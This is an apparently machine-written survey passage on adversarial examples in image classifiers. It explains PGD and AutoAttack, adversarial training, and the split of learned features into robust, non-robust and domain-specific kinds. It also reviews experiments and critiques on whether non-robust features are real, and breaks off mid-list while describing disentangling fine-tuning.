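# Separating robust, non-robust and domain-specific features in neural network representations

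## What makes a learned feature robust, non-robust or domain-specific?

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship", and predicts the class with the highest score. Such a network can label well over 90% of unseen test pictures correctly and still mislabel copies of those pictures that look identical to a person. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to cause such an error.

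One line of research attributes a network's errors on adversarial inputs to the kinds of features it learns, and tries to separate those kinds inside the network. Robust features predict the class even when someone alters the input, while non-robust features predict it only when the input is unaltered. Domain-specific features carry no information about the class but indicate whether the input is clean or adversarial.

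### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces it. The three researchers computed the change in a single step. They took the gradient of the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) with respect to every pixel, kept only the sign, and moved each pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.

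*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. Let x be an image that a classifier labels correctly. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a different class and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Some experiments use Euclidean distance (ℓ2) instead, and budgets in the two measures are not comparable.

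The standard attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats the single step of 2014 many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack typically starts from a random point within the budget and runs for 10 to 100 steps. Against a network with no special training it is devastating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, measured 95.1% clean accuracy for such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.0% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

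A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, however, because PGD may miss an adversarial example that exists. The robust accuracy it measures is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein identified PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, as two reasons the bound can be loose. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the predictions.

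Their remedy, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack uses random search, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published defences without random components, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences. For one network with 93.5% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy attack alone left robust accuracy at 89.5%, while the attack with the other loss reduced it to zero.

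Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It has become a common standard for evaluating defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defence models.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues put this as a min-max problem:

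minimise over θ: E( max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here E is the average over the data and δ is a change within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, in practice a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the trained network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) later reported 47.04% for the same defence under 20-step PGD with smaller steps, and AutoAttack gives 44.04%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name and settings of the attack.

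Zhang and colleagues also introduced TRADES, a widely used variant that minimises the loss on clean images plus a weighted penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.43% under their own PGD attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% on these images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a simple artificial setting, and argued that robust networks learn fundamentally different features from standard ones. Making that argument precise requires a definition of a feature.

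### Features and representations

A network computes its class scores layer by layer, and the vector of activations at a layer before the scores is its *representation* of the input. Most work on separating features uses a late layer, from which the network computes the scores with little more than a weighted sum.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a *feature* as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. Each activation in the network's next-to-last layer is a feature, and how furry the animal in a picture looks would be one too if someone could compute it. The definition assumes that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it seem ten times as informative.

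The definitions are simplest for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ greater than 0, if

E( y · f(x) ) ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the condition requires the feature to agree with the label on average. If a feature reliably disagrees with the label, its negative is useful.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ greater than 0, if

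E( min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ

The minimum is taken inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each image, knowing its label. To be robust, a feature must still agree with the label on average after the worst change to each image. A *useful, non-robust* feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its average agreement after the worst changes is negative, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

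Whether a feature is robust in this sense depends on the data distribution and the set of allowed changes. The same feature can be robust when changes are limited to 2/255 and non-robust when the limit is 8/255. The definition doesn't mention human perception. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but this doesn't follow from the definition and needs separate evidence.

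In the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Standard training lowers a loss that depends only on how well this sum agrees with the label, so it uses any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training instead computes the loss after the worst-case change to the input, so a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

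Under these definitions, a feature can count as useful and non-robust even if all of its information about the class comes from a robust feature, a gap that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. This happens when a robust feature is added to a quantity unrelated to the class that an attacker can change by a large amount. The sum still agrees with the label on clean data, but an attack can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments with altered training sets rule out this explanation for the non-robust features that real networks use.

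Applying these definitions to whole representations rather than single features adds a complication. Wang, Li and colleagues call a representation useful if *some* classifier on top of it agrees with the label on average, and robust if *some* classifier still does so under attack. One robust component is then enough to make the whole vector robust, because a classifier can use that component alone. A representation is non-robust only if it contains nothing that any classifier could use under attack, which is a demanding standard for the "non-robust" half of a network.

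### An example with seven features

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial setting with one feature that matches the label with probability p and many others that are each weakly correlated with the label. Averaging enough of the weak features gives accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, but a small shift in all of them at once destroys that accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues objected that this makes non-robust features look sufficient for the best possible accuracy, and built a variant in which robust and non-robust features are both imperfect.

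In the variant, each input consists of seven numbers, four of size 0.01 and three of size 1. Each number has the same sign as the label with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The attacker may change every number by up to ε = 0.02.

After rescaling to variance 1, all seven features are equally useful, since each has an average agreement with the label of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attack shifts a number whose size before rescaling is 1 by 0.02, its average agreement falls only from 0.6 to 0.58. For a number of size 0.01, the same shift is twice the number's size, so +0.01 becomes −0.01 and the average agreement falls to −1.4. The three large features are therefore robust, and the four small ones are non-robust.

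Now let a classifier take a majority vote over the signs of all seven. It is right whenever at least four match the label, which happens with probability 96.7%, and no classifier can do better on clean inputs. Under attack its accuracy is 0%: the attacker turns all four small features against the label, and the three large ones can never outvote them. A vote over the three large features alone is right when at least two match, with probability 89.6%, and the attack changes nothing because it cannot reverse any of their signs. (Wang, Li and colleagues print 94.4% and 88.0%, because their sums leave out the probabilities of the remaining features and the cases with more errors.)

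In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by 7.1 points, and more data or a better training method would not recover the loss. The four small features alone, with ties broken at random, also reach 89.6% on clean inputs. Neither group is as accurate alone as the two are together, which is why it helps to keep both kinds of feature in separate places instead of discarding the non-robust ones. The example exaggerates the benefit, though. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, using both parts of the representation beat using the non-robust part alone by only 0.4 to 1.0 points on clean images.

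### Features that reveal the domain

The third category, domain-specific features, comes from domain adaptation, where a *domain* is the set that an input comes from, such as photographs or sketches. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan et al., 2020) treats clean images and adversarial examples as two domains and trains a *domain discriminator*, a small classifier that predicts from the representation which domain an input belongs to. If the discriminator succeeds, the representation must contain something that differs between the domains.

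*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) separates domain-specific features from robust and non-robust ones, using a model with three encoders. As the paper describes them, domain-specific features should let a discriminator tell clean inputs from adversarial ones and should have no association with the class. In the notation used above, let s be +1 for a clean input and −1 for an adversarial one. A domain-specific feature then has a clearly positive average of s · f(x), but its average of y · f(x) is zero in both domains, whereas a useful feature has a positive average of y · f(x). Strictly, having no association with the class is a stronger condition than having a zero average.

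Extending the seven-feature example slightly shows what such a feature could look like. Suppose the attacker pushes every number by the full 0.02 against the label. A large number then has size 0.98 or 1.02, while on clean inputs its size is always 1. Its sign still carries information about the class, but its size only reveals whether the input was attacked. A more careful attacker would reverse the sign of only the small numbers that match the label. The majority vote would fail just as badly, and every number would have the same size as on clean inputs.

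Domain-specific features depend on the attack that produced the examples. A robust feature must meet its condition under every change within the perturbation budget, whereas a domain-specific feature only has to mark the changes that one particular attack makes. A discriminator that is nearly perfect on PGD examples may therefore have learned the traces that PGD leaves.

Wang, Deng and colleagues class non-robust features as irrelevant to the domain, even though an attack works by changing them. This makes sense for a non-robust feature taken by itself. After a successful attack on a picture of a cat, the feature may have a value that is ordinary for a dog, so that value alone doesn't distinguish the picture from a clean picture of a dog. The conflict appears only when the feature is compared with the robust features, which still indicate a cat. The table describes the three kinds of feature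 as they are defined, and experiments are needed to show how closely real networks match this ideal.

| Kind of feature | Predicts the class on clean inputs | Predicts the class under attack | Reveals the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-robust | Yes | No; an attack can make it indicate a wrong class | Not by itself |
| Domain-specific | No | No | Yes |

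## Are non-robust features real properties of the data?

A network with a separate part for non-robust features makes sense only if such features exist and carry information about the class. Adversarial examples might instead exploit accidents in the shape of the learned boundary between classes, in places where the network saw little training data. The separate part would then have no signal to store.

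Ilyas and colleagues tested the feature explanation by changing the training data but not the training method. They tried to remove the non-robust features from one training set, and built others in which only the non-robust features match the labels.

### A training set without non-robust features

The first construction produces a *robustified dataset*. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with a Euclidean (ℓ2) budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1.
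2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so that the robust network's representation of it comes as close as possible to its representation of x.
4. Give the resulting image the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, without adversarial examples.

Step 3 minimises ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ over images z, where g maps an image to its representation. The class of the starting image is unrelated to the label of x, so features left over from it cannot help to predict that label. If the matching changes only the features that the robust network uses, no other features remain useful. Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce this condition directly, and later work casts doubt on whether it holds.

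They then tested the new network on the original CIFAR-10 test images, both clean and under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

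Standard training on the robustified images gave a partly robust network. The control in the last row used a standard network instead of the robust one in steps 1 and 3 and gave almost no robustness, so the procedure doesn't create robustness by itself. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the old network's weights.

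At the larger budget, training on the robustified images still gave less than a third of the robustness of adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. At the smaller budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on robustified test images and about 48% on ordinary ones. Filtering the data once to discard non-robust features is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, since it lowers clean accuracy more and gives less robustness.

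### Training sets that look mislabelled

The second construction keeps the non-robust features and makes everything else useless or misleading:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to the target class.
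4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, since a clear picture of a cat might have the label "deer". Yet a network trained on it classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

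The fixed rule is a stricter test than random targets. With random targets, the attack may slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and the new network could learn from those, an effect known as *robust feature leakage*. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the training images predicts the wrong answer at test time. If every training cat is labeled "deer", a network that relies on visible content will call a clean cat a deer. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the test images.

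Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small changes alter that network's predictions much less often, so the altered images contain little non-robust signal for their new labels. Under the fixed rule, the resulting classifier scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content.

These experiments are the main reason for keeping non-robust features. The signal that the attack inserts into training images also occurs in clean test images and predicts their class, so it cannot be only an artifact of the first network. A method that discards it loses real information. The experiments don't measure how much that information adds once a network has the robust features, which matters more to a method that keeps both.

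### Value and cost on inputs that nobody attacks

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the relabelling construction with random targets to medical images instead of everyday photographs, using five datasets from the MedMNIST collection and a budget of 4/255 per pixel value. Networks that learned only from the relabelled images beat guessing on all five datasets. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The paper does not report the fixed-rule version, so some leakage of robust features is possible, although the 48-point margin on PathMNIST seems too large for leakage alone.

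One experiment used the TRADES loss to train networks that rely mainly on robust features, and compared them with standard networks on clean test images and on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and compression.

| Dataset and test images | Standard network | Mainly robust features |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
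| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On clean images, the standard networks did better on all five datasets, by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, the robust networks did better on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. These differences are only a rough measure of what non-robust features contribute, because adversarial training may change more about a network than the features it uses. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not train any of the networks on corrupted images. Doing so might have narrowed the gap.

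Whether to keep non-robust features depends on which images the classifier will be used on. A network with separate parts for robust and non-robust features could in principle use both parts on images like those it was trained on and only the robust part on others. But a person or another component would have to recognise which case applies.

Non-robust features may also cause errors on clean photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard network with an adversarially trained (robust) one on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 of them (10.00%), and only the robust network was right on 2,140 (4.28%). They attribute the standard network's errors on those 2,140 to "natural jammers", non-robust signals in an unmodified photograph that indicate the wrong class. When they filtered out the fine detail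 in these photographs, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But the fine detail rarely caused the same errors on its own. When they transplanted it onto other photographs, the network repeated the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases.

The recovery is less impressive than it looks because the 2,140 photographs were chosen for being ones the standard network gets wrong. Its accuracy therefore starts at 0%, and any change to the images can only raise it. The group is also unstable. Cropping 2% of each picture removed 738 photographs from the group and added 873 others, and different architectures produced largely different groups. Many of these photographs may be borderline cases on which any two networks would disagree. Comparing two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights would show how many.

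Even if the explanation is right, non-robust features can still be useful, since a useful feature may be wrong on some images. A method that keeps them needs a way to decide when to trust them. The standard network was right on 76.1% of the photographs, and at least one of the two networks was right on 80.4%. A perfect rule for choosing between the networks would therefore gain about 4 percentage points over the standard network, but the study gives no evidence that such a rule can be found.

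### Do the features help other learning methods?

The classifiers discussed so far learned from labels. *Self-supervised* methods learn a representation from images alone, and a simple classifier can then use that representation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a real feature should be useful under several learning methods, and that non-robust features fail this test.

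Li and colleagues used the image-matching procedure to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one matched to a robust network and one matched to a standard network. They trained on each version with four methods:

- Supervised learning uses the labels.
- Contrastive learning gives similar representations to differently altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling predicts hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones.
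- Diffusion learns to remove noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each representation and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. Because some methods work better than others regardless of the data, they divided each result by the same method's accuracy after training on the original images. A score of 1 means training on the altered images gave the same accuracy as training on the originals.

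| Learning method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The non-robust version scored 0.645 under supervised learning and between 0.074 and 0.141 under the other methods. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks, and those did not transfer to other methods either. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

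This does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments all used labels, and the supervised score of 0.914 confirms their result. The low scores also have a less damaging explanation. Images in the non-robust version still look much like the random pictures they started from, and that visible content is unrelated to their labels. A method trained without labels gains little from representing a faint signal when the visible content dominates the picture. The experiment therefore shows only that self-supervised methods don't pick up these features, not that the features carry no information.

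The result still suggests that a network needs labels to learn the non-robust part of a representation, and that this part is probably of little use outside the classification task it was trained for. Anyone reusing the representation for another purpose would probably lose little by discarding that part.

### Entanglement with visible features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) questions another implication of the split, that robust and non-robust features respond to different things in an image. Some non-robust features might respond to artefacts of the dataset that have no connection with the visible object. Others might respond to small pieces of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose. This texture predicts "dog", but a small change can erase or imitate it while the dog as a whole stays recognisable. The paper calls such a feature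 *entangled* with the robust one, because both respond to parts of the same pattern.

One test for entanglement combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained on relabelled images, from which it should learn only non-robust features, was tested on robustified images, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the network could do no better than guess.

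The network trained with random targets scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The score depended on how robust the network used to generate the test images was (for ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1). Leakage of robust features could explain some of this, so Springer and colleagues also used the fixed rule, under which any robust features the network learned should push its score below chance. It still scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-rule network scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%. The ImageNet result is convincing, but the fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence because it is only 1 to 4 points above chance.

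The test assumes that robustified images contain no useful non-robust features of their own. If some remain, the network could recognise them directly. That would weaken the experiment but not necessarily the hypothesis, because the procedure matches only the robust network's representation. Any other predictive detail in the images must therefore be somehow connected to it.

Entanglement complicates all three strategies. A method that discards every fragile pattern may also discard some of the evidence that robust features depend on. A method that isolates non-robust features may produce two parts with overlapping information about the same object, and an objective that forces the parts to be unrelated could then damage one of them. A method that keeps both kinds of feature will gain less than it would from independent sources like those in the seven-feature example.

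Springer and colleagues also found that networks share some features more than others. A standard network correctly classified 79.9% of test images matched to a slightly robust network (budget 1/16), but only 58.3% of those matched to another standard network. So some of what a standard network learns seems to be of little use to another network with the same architecture and training data.

### Blind spots of a single network

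Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples might not involve non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed examples that fool one network but not others like it, and a new network trained on them could not learn the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases *adversarial bugs*, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights, and measures how common they are.

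They attacked one network and showed the results to an ensemble of four others, which had the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. Let F(x) be the ensemble's average prediction for an image x, and let JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Their score for an adversarial example is

JS( F(original), F(adversarial) ) / average JS between clean images of the two classes

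A score near 1 means that the attack shifted the ensemble's prediction about as much as replacing the picture with a clean one of the other class would. A score near 0 means that the ensemble's prediction hardly moved, so the attack exploited a weakness specific to the network it targeted.

On CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 fell quickly as the budget grew:

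| Network under attack | Budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 3.5% |

The score measures whether several similar networks share a weakness, but that weakness may not come from the data. All five networks could have the same flaw because they share an architecture. To address this, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment. With ordinary adversarial examples, accuracy was 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed rule, roughly in line with the original results. With examples designed to leave the ensemble's prediction unchanged, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. A new network therefore learns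 almost nothing about the classes from examples that don't affect the ensemble. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so the cut-off of 0.1 is a choice made for convenience.

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on a standard network changes features that other networks also use, so isolating those features addresses the right weakness. After adversarial training, however, more than a third of the attacks that still succeed at that budget exploit blind spots. Moving non-robust features to a separate part of the representation does not fix these blind spots.

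Blind spots seem to need a different remedy. Crawford and colleagues tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the features that the ensemble shares remained at 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255), the same as for a standard network, compared with 0.051 (13/255) for an adversarially trained network.

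### The robustified dataset under stronger attacks

Both Li and colleagues and Crawford and colleagues re-examined the robustified dataset and found it much less effective than the original figures suggest. Li and colleagues rebuilt it and tested the resulting network at the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 15.71% under 1,000 steps of PGD but 3.65% under AutoAttack. They suspect that PGD was less effective because the gradients gave it no useful direction. If so, most of the robustness that Ilyas and colleagues measured at this budget may not have been real.

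Crawford and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value and used targeted PGD, which pushes an image toward one chosen wrong class. Their network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 2.0% partly because the attack was much larger than the original one. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget that Ilyas and colleagues used for this network. The AutoAttack result at the original budget is therefore the more serious problem for their claim.

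The two groups explain the weakness differently. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model rather than the data. Crawford and colleagues tested whether blind spots were responsible and found that they mostly were not. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained with robustified images scored below 0.1. The rest changed features that similarly trained networks share, so non-robust features had returned.

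To confirm this, they repeated the matching procedure with the network trained on robustified images as the source. As with a standard network, the new images resembled their random starting images rather than the images whose representations they were meant to match. Crawford and colleagues argue, citing the entanglement hypothesis, that robust features contain useful non-robust ones. A network trained in the standard way on robustified images can therefore learn those non-robust features again.

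This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that robust features don't exist, because adversarial training produces robust networks from ordinary images. It also implies that preparing the data can achieve only a limited amount. The features a network uses depend on how it processes an image as well as on what the image contains, so a method that discards or isolates non-robust features has to constrain the network during training.

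## How can labels train one part to be robust and another to be non-robust?

An adversarial example that fools a network has two labels, the true class of the image and the wrong class that the network predicts. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on adversarial images with only the wrong labels, and it still learned to recognise clean images, which showed that the wrong labels carry information. A method can therefore use both labels by training one part of the representation to predict the true class of an attacked image and another part to predict the wrong class. This *wrong-label supervision* does not require a list of robust and non-robust features, because the wrong label comes from the attack.

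Two methods apply the idea for opposite purposes. *Adversarial Asymmetric Training* (AAT; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) keeps the non-robust features for the sake of clean accuracy. Disentangling fine-tuning, from *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), models and removes the features that an attack disturbs.

### Why clean images cannot separate the parts

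AAT uses two encoder networks to compute the representation of an image x. One produces the robust part r(x) and the other produces the non-robust part n(x). A shared classifier C computes class scores from both parts, written C(r, n), or from one part with the other replaced by zeros, written C(r, 0) or C(0, n).

Nothing in this architecture makes r robust. Suppose the encoders learn only from clean images, by minimising

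CE( C(r(x), n(x)), y )

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and y the true label. Exchanging the two encoders, along with the classifier's weights for each, leaves this loss exactly the same. For every solution with the robust features in r there is an equally good one with them in n, and there are many more in which both parts hold a mixture. Training each part to predict the label on its own wouldn't help either, because both parts would then have the same task.

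In the earlier example with seven features, all seven numbers are equally useful on clean inputs, so the labels provide no basis for putting the small ones in one encoder and the large ones in the other. After the attack, only the small numbers consistently indicate the wrong label, so an encoder trained to predict the wrong label on attacked inputs will use them.

### The asymmetric loss

Let x′ be an adversarial version of x that the network assigns to a wrong class y′. Apart from any weights on its terms, the AAT loss is

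CE( C(r(x), n(x)), y ) + CE( C(r(x′), 0), y ) + CE( C(0, n(x′)), y′ )

Suppose x is a photograph of a cat and the attack makes the network predict "dog". The clean term trains both parts together to predict "cat" on the original photograph. The robust term trains r alone to predict "cat" on the attacked photograph, which is ordinary adversarial training applied to half of the network. The non-robust term trains n alone to predict "dog" on the attacked photograph, which in effect builds the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues into the training of one encoder.

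The clean term also rules out a shortcut. The seven-feature example has only two classes, so an encoder could recover the true label of an attacked input by predicting the opposite of the class the small numbers indicate. On clean inputs, the same rule would usually give the wrong answer and raise the clean loss. The shortcut is less useful with ten classes anyway, because knowing one wrong class still leaves nine possibilities.

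An extended version, AAT++, adds two more terms to this loss. These terms reduce clean accuracy slightly and make the network a little harder to attack when it uses both parts.

### Two classifiers in one network

Wang, Li and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, a large architecture common in this field. When the classifier used both parts, clean accuracy was 95.2% for AAT and 94.1% for AAT++. AAT matched their standard network (95.1%), avoiding the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

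The combined classifier isn't robust, though. Under attack, its accuracy was 0.0% for AAT and 9.8% for AAT++, about the level of guessing. By design, n learns to give evidence for the wrong class on attacked images, and the combined classifier includes that evidence in its scores. AAT with both parts behaves much like a standard network.

Robustness comes from reading r alone. The robust part of AAT++ reached 39.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, the same as Wang, Li and colleagues report for their adversarial training baseline. That baseline was the "half-half" variant, which trains on clean and adversarial images in equal shares. Mixing in clean images usually raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Zhou and colleagues measured 49.57% for training on adversarial images alone, using a WideResNet-34-10 under 20-step PGD at the same budget. The two papers' training settings differ,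 so the 10-point difference is only approximate, but AAT++ matched a fairly weak form of adversarial training.

The network therefore contains an accurate classifier and a moderately robust one. To get both clean accuracy and robustness, a user of AAT needs a rule for choosing between the classifiers for each image. One option is to treat disagreement between the two as a sign of an attack.

### Measuring the split by accuracy

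Wang, Li and colleagues measure separation as the robust part's accuracy under attack minus the non-robust part's. Two parts with the same mixture of features would score about zero. The score is highest when attacks always mislead the non-robust part, and it then equals the robust part's accuracy under attack. A robust part with 39.9% accuracy under attack therefore cannot score above 39.9 points, however clean the separation is.

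A large gap doesn't prove that the non-robust part has learned anything. If that part ignored the image and always predicted "truck", it would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, attacked or not. With the robust part at 39.9%, the gap would still be 29.9 points. The gap therefore needs to be read together with the non-robust part's clean accuracy. AAT's non-robust part does well on clean images, where it alone comes within about one point of the two parts together.

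The accuracy gap is also weak evidence that the two parts store different information. The robust part could contain a copy of everything in the non-robust part, and neither accuracy would change as long as the classifier gave the copy no weight. Wrong-label supervision trains each part to predict something different under attack, but it has no term that stops them from storing the same information.

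### Fitting the disturbed features in order to remove them

Disentangling fine-tuning is a form of *adversarial fine-tuning*, which takes a network that has had standard training and trains it for a few more passes over the data with adversarial examples. This takes much less computation than full adversarial training. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method of this kind, ARREST, which aims to preserve the standard network's representations of clean images while the network becomes robust.

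Zhou and colleagues started by tracking the distance between the last hidden layer's representations of clean images and of their adversarial versions. This distance tended to grow during fine-tuning under three existing methods of this kind. They attribute the growth to *confused features*, the part of an adversarial image's representation that the attack has disturbed. They call the rest *intrinsic features* and identify them with the representation of the clean image.

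To model the two, they insert two linear blocks between the last hidden layer and the final classifier. Each block is a matrix that multiplies the representation. Let h(x′) be the representation of an adversarial image x′ and W the matrix of the final classifier. The blocks D₁ and D₂ compute

f₁ = D₁ h(x′) and f₂ = D₂ h(x′)

where f₁ should contain the intrinsic features and f₂ the confused ones. Three losses train them:

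- L₁ = CE( W f₂, y′ ) fits f₂ to a wrong label y′, the incorrect class with the highest score according to f₁.
- L₂ = −D( f₁, f₂ ) pushes f₁ away from f₂. The distance D is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
- L₃ = CE( W f₁, y ) + γ · D( f₁, h₀(x) ) trains f₁ to predict the true label and to point in the same direction as h₀(x), the original network's representation of the clean image.

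The total is αL₁ + βL₂ + L₃, and Zhou and colleagues suggest α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and γ = 25 in most cases. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Attack the current network with 10 steps of PGD, using the scores from f₁.
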